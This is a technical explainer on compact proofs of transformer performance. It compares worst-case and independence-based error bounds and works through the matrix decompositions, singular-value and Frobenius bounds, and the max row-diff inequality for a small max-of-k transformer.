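# Worst-case and independence-based error bounds in compact proofs of transformer performance

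## Compact proofs and the two ways of adding up errors

A compact proof is a mathematical proof that a particular trained neural network achieves at least a certain level of performance on a task, using less computation than running the network on every possible input. It saves computation by drawing on mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's learned weights into an algorithm a person can follow. No such explanation is complete. The part of the network's computation that it leaves unexplained is called the *residue*, error terms or structureless noise. A proof has to bound the residue's effect, and the bound depends heavily on how the prover adds up many small errors, which might all point in the same direction or be unrelated to one another.

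The networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up one vector for each token and another for the token's position, and adds the two. An attention head then moves information between positions. At the position where the network makes its prediction, the head computes a score for every token in the sequence, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. A final matrix converts the result into logits, one number per vocabulary item, and the prediction is the item with the largest logit. In the smallest transformers, everything except the softmax is addition and matrix multiplication. If we ignore position, the score between two tokens is one entry of a product of four matrices: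 the embedding table, a "query" matrix, a "key" matrix and the embedding table again.

### The proof template

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on a network's average score:

$$b \le \bar s, \qquad \bar s = \mathbb{E}\big[f(M(t),\, l)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ an input, $l$ its correct label and $f$ a scoring function. The average score over the distribution of inputs and labels is $\bar s$, and $b$ is the lower bound the proof certifies. If $f$ is accuracy, the theorem means that the network answers correctly on at least a fraction $b$ of inputs.

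The proof has two components. The first, $C$, is a computation that takes any set of weights for the architecture and returns a number. The second, $Q$, is an argument that, for every set of weights, this number is at most the true expected score. Running $C$ on the actual network's weights produces $b$, and the whole proof consists of $Q$ and a trace of that run.

$Q$ does not refer to particular weights, and any reasonable $Q$ is much shorter than even the list of weights. So Gross and colleagues approximate the length of a proof by the amount of computation needed to run $C$. They measure both how this computation scales with the size of the model and the input, and how many floating-point operations it takes. They measure tightness as the ratio $b/\bar s$. $Q$ applies to real numbers, while the computer runs $C$ in floating-point arithmetic. They describe how a prover could account for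 that difference, but they leave this work for later.

The empty proof and the brute-force proof are the two extremes. In the empty proof, $C$ returns zero whatever the weights are. This takes no computation and is valid, but it only proves that accuracy is at least zero, which is a vacuous bound (one too weak to be informative). In the brute-force proof, $C$ runs the network on every input and averages the scores, which gives $b = \bar s$ exactly. Gross and colleagues test a small transformer that outputs the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, for which brute force requires $64^4$ inputs (about 17 million) and roughly $2^{47}$ operations. With twenty integers, it would require about $2^{148}$ operations, which they estimate is $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

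A useful proof lies in between, and an explanation of the network lets $C$ skip work without giving up the whole bound. Proof length can therefore measure how good the understanding is, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which applies the method to learned features inside a network, uses it this way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents the method as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other means, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the computation the proof requires to measure simplicity.

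### Pessimal ablation

Interpretability researchers routinely test an explanation by ablation. They replace the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant, usually with an uninformative value such as zero, and check whether the network still performs well. When Gross and colleagues did this to the part of the attention score that depends on token position, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is good evidence that the part does not matter, but it covers only one replacement.

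A *pessimal ablation* turns an interpretability experiment into a proof by replacing the network's unexplained parts with the values that hurt performance most. If the network still answers correctly, it must also answer correctly with its real values, because they can't hurt performance more than the worst ones.

Taking each component's worst case separately also loosens the bound. Searching for the worst values on every input would take as much computation as brute force, so the prover groups inputs and uses each component's worst value over the group. Suppose two components depend on the same token $y$, one contributing $k(y)$ and the other $-k(y)$, with $k$ ranging from −5 to 5. Their sum is always zero, but a prover who minimises them separately gets −10, because the two components reach their worst values at different tokens and $y$ can't be both at once. The resulting bound is still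 valid, but it allows for worse behaviour than the real network can produce.

### Two rules for a total

Let the residue consist of $n$ errors $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, each no larger than $e$ in absolute value. The worst-case rule is

$$\Big|\sum_i \delta_i\Big| \le n e,$$

and it holds however the errors combine. The second rule starts from the square of the total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_j].$$

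If the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, every term in the second sum is zero. The rest is at most $ne^2$, so the typical (root-mean-square) total is at most $\sqrt{n}\,e$, with equality when every error has size exactly $e$.

If 100 errors each have size 0.01, the worst-case bound on their sum is 1 and the independence-based estimate is 0.1. Dividing the bound by the estimate gives a *gap* of 10. (Elsewhere the useful gap is the worst-case bound divided by the true error, and the two gaps can differ a great deal.) If the right answer leads its nearest rival by 0.5, the worst-case bound is too large to certify the prediction, even though the independence-based estimate suggests that the prediction is right.

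The total reaches 1 only if all 100 errors have full size and the same sign. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all 100 match would be $2^{-99}$, or about $10^{-30}$.

When the errors differ in size, the two rules give $\sum_i|\delta_i|$ and $\big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\big)^{1/2}$. The ratio of the first to the second can reach $\sqrt n$ but may be much smaller. For example, with one error of 1 and ninety-nine of 0.001, the rules give 1.099 and 1.00005, so they nearly agree. A wide gap requires many errors of comparable size.

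Numerical analysis uses the same two ways of adding up errors. Numerical analysts have modelled rounding errors as random variables since the first digital computers. *A New Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Mary) quotes James Wilkinson's 1961 rule of thumb that the error can be expected to grow with $n$ no faster than the square root of the worst-case growth. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) gave the first rigorous justification of that rule for a wide class of algorithms. Let $u$ be the largest relative error of one rounding. The classical worst-case constant for $n$ operations is $nu/(1-nu)$, while the paper's probabilistic constant is roughly $\lambda\sqrt n\,u$, where $\lambda$ is a small number that sets the confidence level.

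As in the proof setting, the worst-case bound can be too loose to be useful in practice. Connolly, Higham and Mary observe in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that in 16-bit half precision, $nu$ passes 1 once $n$ exceeds 2,048, after which the worst-case analysis cannot guarantee a single correct digit. At the same $n$, $\sqrt n\,u$ is about 0.022 (calculated from their value of $u$). Machine learning nevertheless works well in half precision, and according to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which designs tests for low-precision graphics-processor code, growth like $\sqrt n$ fits observed errors far better than growth like $n$.

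### Why products make it worse

A transformer multiplies chains of matrices, and each entry of a product $AB$ is a sum, $\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$. If the inner dimension is $d$ and the entries of $A$ and $B$ have sizes $a$ and $b$, the worst-case size of this sum is $d\,ab$, while the estimate for uncorrelated terms is $\sqrt d\,ab$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. A chain of $m$ matrices contains $m-1$ nested sums, so the factor grows to $d^{(m-1)/2}$.

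For the attention score, $m$ is 4, and in the models of Gross and colleagues $d$ is 32, so one entry of the product is a sum over $32^3 = 32{,}768$ routes through the chain. Adding the routes in the worst way gives 32,768 times the size of one route, while adding them as uncorrelated gives about 181 times that size. The gap between the two is therefore also a factor of about 181, compared with less than 6 for a single sum over 32 terms. These figures assume idealised matrices whose entries all have the same size, and a careful prover can use better inequalities. Still, worst-case adding also gave a loose bound in practice. Gross and colleagues took a rank-one approximation of each factor (its single strongest pattern, a column times a row) and assumed the worst about how the leftovers combine. Their bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error and made the certified accuracy trivial.

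The routes are not independent, since thousands of them pass through the same matrix entry. But if the entries are independent with mean zero, any two different routes are *uncorrelated*, which is the only property the calculation used.

### Zero mean, zero correlation, independence

People often say "assume the errors are independent" when a weaker assumption would be enough, or when they haven't checked everything they need to assume. Three separate assumptions are involved.

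The square-root rule fails if the errors don't have zero mean, no matter how unrelated they are. If 100 independent errors each have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.01, their total has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the systematic part is already larger than the random part. With 10,000 such errors, the total has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1.

Variances add when the errors have **zero correlation**. This condition is hard to meet when $n$ is large, because small correlations accumulate across about $n^2/2$ pairs. If every pair among $n$ zero-mean errors of size $e$ has correlation $\rho$, the typical total is $e\sqrt{n(1+(n-1)\rho)}$. For the 100 errors of 0.01, a correlation of 0.1 raises the total from 0.1 to 0.33. Negative correlation lowers the total, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low.

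**Full independence.** Variances determine the typical size of a total but give little information about how often it is enormous, and a proof about attention scores depends on the *largest* error anywhere in a matrix. As an artificial example, suppose we toss seven fair coins, each worth +1 or −1, and multiply together the values in each non-empty set of coins. This gives 127 products, each +1 or −1, and any two of them are uncorrelated. If we scale them to errors of ±0.01, the square-root rule predicts a typical total of 0.113, which is exactly the root-mean-square value. But when all seven coins show +1, which happens once in 128 tosses on average, every error is +0.01 and the total reaches its worst case of 1.27. On all other tosses the total is −0.01. If each of the 4,096 entries in a 64-by-64 matrix were a total from a new toss of the seven coins, about 32 would be at the worst case.

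Independence excludes this behaviour, provided the individual errors also have thin tails, meaning that very large values are very rare, as is the case for bounded errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Higham and Mary use, a sum of $n$ independent zero-mean errors of size at most $e$ exceeds $\lambda\sqrt n\,e$ with probability at most $2\exp(-\lambda^2/2)$. For the 100 errors, that keeps the total below 0.3 with probability at least 97.8%. To cover a whole matrix, one adds up the failure probabilities of its entries. For 4,096 entries and a 5% overall risk, Hoeffding's inequality limits the largest entry to about 4.9 times the typical one, while Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variances, gives a limit of 286 times. The errors within each entry must be independent for the Hoeffding bound, but the entries need not be independent of one another. Predicting the size of the largest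 entry, rather than just bounding it, also requires an assumption about how the entries are related.

Errors are *mean independent* if each has expected value zero given all the earlier ones. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) places this condition between zero correlation and independence. Connolly and colleagues show that it suffices for the $\sqrt n\,u$ result, and that it holds for the errors from stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities. Because the computer generates this randomness itself, the square-root rule for stochastic rounding is a theorem with a stated probability of failure and no further assumption about the errors.

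### The presumption of independence

A trained network tosses no coins once training is over. Its weights are fixed, its residue is a fixed table of numbers, and the correlations among them are whatever they are. A researcher who applies the square-root rule to it is relying on a default, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state that default for a product. If nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, estimate

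$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

and revise the estimate if a relation turns up. They do not claim the principle as new; the mathematician Terence Tao had articulated it in essentially this form in 2012. Their contribution is to ask what a formal version would look like, a procedure they name a heuristic estimator. Applied to two zero-mean errors, the presumption sets $\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_j]$ to zero, which is precisely the step that removed the cross terms above.

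The main example comes from number theory. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Presuming that "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent gives an estimate of about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes up to $N$. All known corrections raise this estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning fails for pairs $x$ and $x+1$. It gives the same estimate, but one of any two consecutive integers is even, so the only pair of primes is 2 and 3.

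Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, since there may happen to be a few more or fewer twin primes than expected. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that someone notices a relation that invalidates the estimate. The probabilities from such an argument cover only the first kind. Likewise, an estimate that the 100 errors typically total 0.1 allows for a total of 0.15 by chance, but not for an unnoticed pattern in the weights.

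The first rule gives a theorem and the second an estimate, although numerical analysts call both "bounds". A probabilistic error bound is a theorem about random variables, and it describes a particular calculation only as well as those variables model its rounding errors. Higham and Mary give examples where their model fails: adding moderately sized integers produces no rounding error, repeated operands produce the same error twice, and some non-pathological calculations have strongly correlated rounding errors. Critics have called probabilistic analysis of rounding futile because roundoffs do not behave like random variables. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) reports this objection and still carries out such an analysis. The standard reply, which Higham and Mary take from William Kahan, is that a model can treat errors as random and uncorrelated and still be useful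 when the errors are correlated or not random.

No valid $Q$ in a compact proof can rest on the square-root rule alone, because $Q$ has to hold for every set of weights, including those whose residues line up perfectly. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors in a network don't compound. They suggest that future work relax the worst case to "typical-case heuristic guarantees", and they point to Christiano, Neyman and Xu for these.

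## Separating what is explained from the residue in a max-of-k transformer

Both rules for adding up errors apply to a residue, and what the residue contains depends on what the prover subtracts. Gross and colleagues choose what to subtract for networks that read $k$ integers and output the largest, a task they call max-of-k.

Each network has one layer with one attention head, and no MLP (the non-linear block that follows attention in an ordinary transformer), bias terms or normalisation. The vocabulary is 64 integers, the vectors have 32 entries, and $k=4$, the longest sequence length for which a brute-force check was feasible. This gives each network 8,320 weights. The 151 networks were trained from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of all possible inputs. Their mean accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992, or roughly 13,000 wrong answers per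 network. Gross and colleagues worked out the explanation on one network, seed 123, and then checked its main statistics on all 151.

### Three paths and five matrices

Because softmax is the only non-linear step, the logits split exactly into separate contributions. Gross and colleagues use the three-path split from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The *QK circuit* (query and key) computes the scores that determine how much attention each token gets. The *OV circuit* (output and value) determines what a token adds to the logits when the head attends to it. The *direct path* skips the head and converts the last token straight into logits.

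They also separate the effect of a token from the effect of its position. The network always predicts at the last position, so they add that position's vector to every row of the token table on the query side and call the result $E_q$. For the tokens that the head attends to, they add the average of the four position vectors to the table, giving $\bar E$, and treat only the deviations from that average as position effects. This keeps the position terms small, which helps a prover who will later take the worst case over them separately. Five matrices come out:

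| Matrix | Shape | What one entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | the score that a given last token assigns to a given token, ignoring position |
| EQKP | 64 × 4 | the adjustment to that score for a given position |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | what full attention to a given token adds to a given logit |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | the adjustment to that contribution for a given position |
| EU | 64 × 64 | what the last token adds to a given logit directly |

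The names spell out the products. EQKE, for example, is $E_q Q K^\top \bar E^\top$, where $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key matrices. For a sequence $t_1,\dots,t_4$ with last token $q=t_4$, the network computes

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\big(\mathrm{EVOU}[t_i]+\mathrm{PVOU}[i]\big)+\mathrm{EU}[q],$$

$$\alpha=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{EQKE}[q,t_i]+\mathrm{EQKP}[q,i]}{\sqrt{32}}\right).$$

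These formulas are exact for every input. The approximations start when someone claims that parts of the matrices don't matter.

### Attending to larger tokens and copying them

The explanation is short: the head attends more to larger tokens, and it copies whatever it attends to.

The evidence about attention comes from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of EQKE. An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of patterns, each a column times a row,

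$$M=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\cdots,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $v_i$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first term gives the best rank-one approximation. Across the 151 networks, EQKE has a first singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. It has at most 32 patterns, because the product passes through vectors of 32 entries. Even if all the others were as large as the second, the first would account for more than 99.99% of the sum of squared entries (calculated from those averages).

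The column $u_1$ corresponds to the last token and is nearly constant, with entries around 0.124, compared with 0.125 for an exactly constant unit vector. The row $v_1$ corresponds to the token that receives attention, and its entries increase with the token's value. After division by $\sqrt{32}$, the score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in token value. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token gets about 3.4 times the weight of the token one below it. At that average rate, 40 would get nearly 98% of the attention in the sequence 10, 22, 37, 40. If 39 replaced 37, 40 would get about 77%.

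The nearly constant entries still vary somewhat. If the entries of a 64-entry unit vector average 0.124, they must spread by roughly 10% around that average, so the preference for large numbers is steeper for some last tokens than for others. The light and dark bands in the heatmap of EQKE for seed 123 reflect this. The variation is part of the rank-one pattern, so it doesn't add to the residue.

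Position hardly matters. Gross and colleagues ablated EQKP, the positional part of the attention score, without loss of accuracy, and its scaled entries average only 0.31, about a quarter of one token step. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross recalls, though without certainty, that replacing the whole QK circuit with its rank-one part improves performance.

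Copying depends on the EVOU matrix. Its diagonal entries, which hold what each token adds to its own logit, exceed the other entries in the same row by about 22 on average. For tokens above roughly 6, the diagonal entry is also the largest in its row. The exceptions can determine the answer only when all four tokens are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. PVOU is negligible. EU is also small and mainly favours large outputs, whatever the last token is. This bias is sensible because the maximum of four random tokens is 32 or more in 15 out of 16 sequences.

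The two halves of the explanation are least secure when the largest tokens are close together. In seed 123, a single row of EVOU can separate two logits by about 43. A competitor one step below the maximum gets a third as much attention as the maximum, so it could raise a wrong logit by about 13 relative to the right one. The copying margin is often smaller than that. For about 96% of sequences, Gross and colleagues can count on a margin of only 7. The possible increase falls to 1.1 when the competitor is three steps below the maximum, and to about 0.3 at four steps. A proof can therefore ignore exactly what the head copies from the smaller tokens only when they are well separated from the maximum. Errors in the attention scores also do more damage when the tokens are close.

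### Peeling the score matrix

EQKP and PVOU are small enough for a proof to compute in full. The three 64 × 64 matrices take the most computation. With a vocabulary of size $v$ and vectors of width $d$, multiplying one of them out takes on the order of $v^2d$ operations, which is 131,072 here. The token table has only $vd=2{,}048$ entries. Gross and colleagues wanted a proof whose operation count grows like the number of weights, so they had to reason about EQKE without computing the whole matrix.

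Filan asks Gross why he doesn't just multiply the matrices, since this takes so little computation compared with running every input. Gross agrees that it isn't that bad, even with a vocabulary of 50,000. He is concerned about networks with non-linear steps between the matrices, where the prover would have to consider all the ways those steps might interact. Max-of-k is a place to practise reasoning that avoids this computation. At this size, the paper's operation counts show no saving. Rounded to powers of two, the proof that multiplies out EQKE takes $2^{21}$ operations, and the one that uses a low-rank approximation takes $2^{22}$.

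The simpler of the two decompositions removes only the pattern that the explanation describes, by projecting $E_q$ onto $u_1$ and $\bar E$ onto $v_1$. Because $u_1$ is nearly constant, the query-side projection gives every token nearly the same average vector. On the key side, each token keeps only a multiple of one vector, and the multiple reflects the token's size. Multiplying these two simplified tables through $Q$ and $K$ reproduces the first singular pattern of EQKE, and the second singular value then bounds what remains.

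Their more complicated decomposition extracts as much simple structure as it can from each factor:

$$E_q=E_q^{(1)}+E_q^{(2)}+E_q^{\perp},\qquad \bar E=\bar E^{(1)}+\bar E^{(2)}+\bar E^{\perp},$$

$$Q=Q^{(1)}+Q^{\perp},\qquad K=K^{(1)}+K^{\perp}.$$

Every numbered piece has rank one. In the two token tables, piece (1) is the projection just described and piece (2) is the strongest singular pattern in what is left. $Q$ and $K$ each lose only their own strongest pattern. Multiplying out the brackets gives $3\times2\times2\times3=36$ products. A product that contains a rank-one factor has rank at most one, and 35 of the 36 contain such a factor. The proof computes those 35 exactly. The remaining product is the leftover matrix,

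$$\mathrm{EQKE\_err}=E_q^{\perp}\,Q^{\perp}\,(K^{\perp})^\top(\bar E^{\perp})^\top.$$

Nothing has gone missing: the 35 products and EQKE_err add up to EQKE.

Most of the 35 are not part of the explanation. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the "most mechanistic" analysis would continue with only the size and query directions, and they remove the rest to get tighter error bounds. The proof therefore calculates some of what the explanation leaves out, and the residue is only the remainder.

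Gross told Filan that the reason for removing two directions from each token table is that both a size direction and a query direction are present. This is plausible because $E_q$ and $\bar E$ are the same embedding table with a different constant row added, so the size pattern that matters on the key side is also present on the query side, where the head makes little use of it. If that pattern stayed in $E_q^\perp$, the supposed noise would include a large and familiar pattern.

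Further peeling requires more computation. Products that share a peeled factor merge, and the sum of all 35 products has rank at most $2+1+1+2=6$ (from the ranks of the pieces). Writing out a rank-$r$ matrix takes about $rv^2$ multiplications, so each additional direction adds at most 1/32 of the multiplications that the proof is meant to avoid. With 32 directions, the proof would save no computation. Gross and colleagues also tried removing two directions from all four factors, which tightened one of their worst-case bounds on the leftover by more than a quarter.

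The prover can peel off directions before or after multiplying the matrices. For a given number of directions, an SVD of the finished product leaves the smallest possible remainder in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and the prover can look up the largest error directly. But this needs the full $v^2d$ multiplication. An intermediate option is to find the singular values of EQKE without forming it, since it is a 64 × 32 matrix times a 32 × 64 one. That takes on the order of $vd^2$ operations, far fewer than $v^2d$ when the vocabulary size $v$ is much larger than the width $d$.

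Separating out the explained part of each matrix before multiplying leaves the residue as four separate matrices, none larger than the original weight matrices. Bounding these one at a time, without multiplying them together, can take only about $vd$ operations. However, the separate bounds don't show how the four residues combine, so the prover has to choose between the worst-case and independence-based rules to estimate their combined error.

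Finding good directions doesn't lengthen the proof. Gross tells Filan that he counts the time to check a proof, not the time to find it, so the proof can list the directions as data. The decomposition is exact for any directions, and the SVD is a good way to choose ones that make the leftover small.

For seed 123, the four leftover matrices look like noise because their entries are roughly normally distributed and plots of their singular patterns show no visible order. Neither observation determines how the matrices behave when multiplied. Rearranging a matrix's entries can completely change the product without changing the histogram, and four matrices that each look random could still be aligned with one another. Gross describes the leftover as roughly random with "a little bit of structure". It is also small. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so only differences within a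 row matter. The largest such difference in EQKE_err is under 2, while one token step changes the unscaled score by about 7 ($1.236\times\sqrt{32}$).

### The copying matrix stays whole

The direct path compresses in much the same way. Gross and colleagues can split EU into a low-rank part and a leftover, or replace each of its rows with the average row, which has little effect on the bound. This works because EU barely depends on the last token.

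Gross and colleagues found no such shortcut for EVOU and had to multiply it out. EVOU copies tokens, so ideally it would resemble the identity matrix, with one large entry in each row, each in a different column. A 64 × 64 identity matrix has 64 equally strong patterns, so removing a few would leave nearly all of it. EVOU can't be exactly the identity, because it passes through vectors of 32 entries and so has rank at most 32. Yet the network arranges 64 tokens in 32 dimensions so that almost every token still raises its own logit most. Gross and colleagues link their failure to compress EVOU to the lack of an explanation for this low-rank copying.

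Row differences don't help much with EVOU, because the proof must establish separately for each token that the difference between the diagonal entry and the rest is large, whereas for EQKE_err it needs every difference within a row to be small. Gross and colleagues suggest that checking this with less computation would need a more elaborate geometric algorithm that tests convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing given sets of points), which they leave unfinished. Their proofs therefore compute EVOU exactly. This adds nothing to the residue, but it keeps the complexity of the whole proof at $v^2d$ however efficiently they handle the attention scores.

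## Bounding the residue in the worst case

A proof that works from a low-rank approximation of the attention scores has to limit how far the leftover, EQKE_err, can tip the head toward a wrong token. Let $q$ be the last token in the sequence, $m$ the largest and $i$ a smaller competitor. The leftover raises the competitor's score relative to the maximum's by EQKE_err$[q,i]$ − EQKE_err$[q,m]$. Gross and colleagues need a limit on this only for competitors some distance below $m$, but they relax it to the largest difference between any two entries in the same row:

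$$\Delta(M)=\max_{r,i,j}\,(M_{ri}-M_{rj}).$$

For seed 123, the row difference of EQKE_err is just under 1.85. Across the 151 networks it is 1.99 ± 0.68 (all "±" figures here are standard deviations across networks).

The prover can find this number directly by multiplying the four leftover factors together and subtracting the smallest entry in each row from the largest. A cruder bound from the finished matrix also works well. Its largest entry in absolute value is just over 1 (1.12 ± 0.40), and no row difference can be more than twice that, which gives a bound of about 2.0. The leftover is the product $A_1A_2A_3A_4$, where $A_1$ is the 64 × 32 leftover of the query-side token table, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the 32 × 32 leftovers of the query and key matrices, and $A_4$ is the 32 × 64 leftover of the key-side table. With vocabulary size $v=64$ and width $d=32$, the last step of the multiplication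 takes $v^2d$ operations, which is the amount of computation the prover set out to avoid. The other methods skip some or all of the multiplication but give looser bounds.

### Singular values

The largest singular value of a matrix, $\sigma_1(M)$, is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector, so $\|Mx\|\le\sigma_1(M)\|x\|$ for every $x$. Take the vector $x$ with 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Its length is $\sqrt2$, and the $r$-th entry of $Mx$ is $M_{ri}-M_{rj}$. Since no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length,

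$$M_{ri}-M_{rj}\;\le\;\|Mx\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\sigma_1(M).$$

The largest singular value of EQKE_err is just under 7.6 for seed 123 (8.4 ± 2.0), so the bound is about 10.7 (11.8 ± 2.8). The bound would be exact only if the difference between tokens $i$ and $j$ lay in the direction the matrix amplifies most, and if the two tokens' scores differed for a single last token and agreed for the other 63. Noise-like errors spread over all the rows, so the bound is well above the true value.

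The prover can find these singular values in $O(vd^2)$ operations without forming the full matrix, as with EQKE itself. Let $X=A_1A_2$ and $Y=(A_3A_4)^\top$, both 64 × 32. The nonzero squared singular values of $XY^\top$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the 32 × 32 matrix $(X^\top X)(Y^\top Y)$.

The same formula applies to the simpler decomposition, where the relevant singular value is the second one of EQKE. For seed 123 this value is just under 15, so the bound on the row difference works out to about 21. Removing the additional directions therefore halves this bound.

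A prover can leave the factors separate by using the inequality $\sigma_1(AB)\le\sigma_1(A)\,\sigma_1(B)$. For seed 123, the largest singular values of the four factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, and multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives a bound of about 43. Across the networks, the four values are 3.79 ± 0.12, 1.525 ± 0.067, 1.513 ± 0.073 and 3.78 ± 0.12, and the bound is 46.8 ± 4.2. This is four times the bound from the multiplied-out matrix, although both use the same fact about singular values.

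The extra factor of four comes from assuming that the factors are aligned. Follow a vector $x$ of length 1 through $B$ and then through $A$:

$$\|ABx\|\;\le\;\sigma_1(A)\,\|Bx\|\;\le\;\sigma_1(A)\,\sigma_1(B).$$

The right-hand inequality is an equality only if $x$ is the input direction that $B$ stretches most. In that case $Bx$ points along $B$'s strongest output direction. The left-hand inequality is an equality only if $Bx$ points along the input direction that $A$ stretches most. Both hold together only if the strongest output direction of $B$ is the strongest input direction of $A$. (If several directions tie for strongest, one match among them is enough.)

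For example, let $A$ stretch the first coordinate by 4 and leave the second unchanged. If $B$ does the same, $AB$ stretches the first coordinate by 16, which is the product of the two norms. If $B$ instead stretches the second coordinate by 4, $AB$ stretches each coordinate by only 4, so the product of the norms is four times too large. A chain of four matrices has three junctions between adjacent matrices, and the norms multiply exactly only if the directions of greatest stretch line up at every junction. For seed 123, misalignment makes the product of the norms about 4 times too large in total, or about 1.6 times per junction (the cube root of 4).

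The same product bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole network, which is the most the network can magnify a change in its input. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular such bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, but notes that it can be overly conservative. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) gives misalignment as one reason.

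Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how much the product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate a network's true Lipschitz constant. They assume that the strongest directions of successive layers are random and that each layer's second singular value is much smaller than its first. Under these assumptions, each activation layer (the non-linear step between two matrices) adds a factor of about $\pi$ to the overestimate. With five linear layers, and so four activation layers, the product is about 100 times too large.

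Random directions would make a worst-case bound even looser for the attention scores, where no activation separates the factors. An activation can switch off exactly those hidden units whose contributions would cancel, and a worst-case bound has to allow for this. The overlap between two random directions then stays near $1/\pi$, or 0.32, however wide the layer is. If no units can be switched off, the overlap is typically $1/\sqrt d$, about 0.18 at width 32.

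The measured loss of 1.6 per junction is much milder because the leftovers don't satisfy the assumption about singular values. The prover has already removed the dominant pattern from each factor, and the remaining patterns have comparable strengths. The average norms across the networks imply that the second singular value of each leftover factor is at least 0.45 times the first. When the strongest directions don't align, others nearly as strong can take their place. Virmaux and Scaman caution that realistic networks may violate the singular-value assumption, and that the directions in different layers aren't independent. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both repeat the point about independence.

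### Frobenius norms

Finding the singular values of the two 64 × 32 factors also takes on the order of $vd^2$ operations, so at this level of detail the bound of 43 takes as much computation as the bound of 10.7 and is four times looser. In ordinary networks, the method that gives 43 has the advantage of working across non-linear layers, where the matrices can't be multiplied together in advance.

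Nor does it become cheap enough if the prover estimates the singular values. The usual fast method, power iteration, multiplies a vector by the matrix again and again until it settles on the strongest direction. At every stage it gives a value no larger than $\sigma_1$, while a proof needs a value that is guaranteed to be no smaller. The best upper limit that Gross and colleagues knew how to verify in less time than a full SVD is the Frobenius norm,

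$$\|M\|_F=\Big(\sum_{r,i}M_{ri}^2\Big)^{1/2}=\Big(\sum_k\sigma_k^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

It is at least $\sigma_1$ by the second expression, and we can compute it in one pass through the entries using the first.

The Frobenius norm gives a reasonably good bound if the residue is multiplied out first. The norm is then about 12 (13.1 ± 1.9), which bounds the row difference by about 17 (18.6 ± 2.7). The prover can also compute it in $vd^2$ operations, because its square is the sum of the diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)(Y^\top Y)$. If the prover leaves the factors separate, their norms are a bit over 10, 4, 4 and 10. The product of these norms is 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732 (2,670 ± 140).

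The Frobenius norm is close to the largest singular value only when a single pattern dominates the matrix, and peeling removes such patterns. In the average leftover factor, the strongest remaining pattern accounts for between an eighth and a seventh of the sum of squared entries, so the Frobenius norm is 2.6 to 2.9 times the largest singular value. Across four factors, these ratios multiply to about 57 (all figures are calculated from the averages). The alignment loss loosens the bound further.

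### The max row-diff inequality

Singular values limit what a matrix does to every possible vector, but the proof only needs vectors that compare two tokens. Gross and colleagues get a better bound by working with these comparisons directly. Define the spread of row $k$ of a matrix $B$ as its largest entry minus its smallest:

$$R_k(B)=\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

The max row-diff inequality states that, for any two matrices that can be multiplied,

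$$\Delta(AB)\;\le\;\max_r\sum_k|A_{rk}|\,R_k(B).$$

To prove it, start with a single row vector $a$. For any pair of columns $i$ and $j$,

$$(aB)_i-(aB)_j=\sum_k a_k\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

Every term compares the same two columns, and the terms can cancel because each has its own sign. Now take the maximum over pairs. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the separate maxima, so

$$\max_{i,j}\sum_k a_k(B_{ki}-B_{kj})\;\le\;\sum_k\max_{i,j}\,a_k(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

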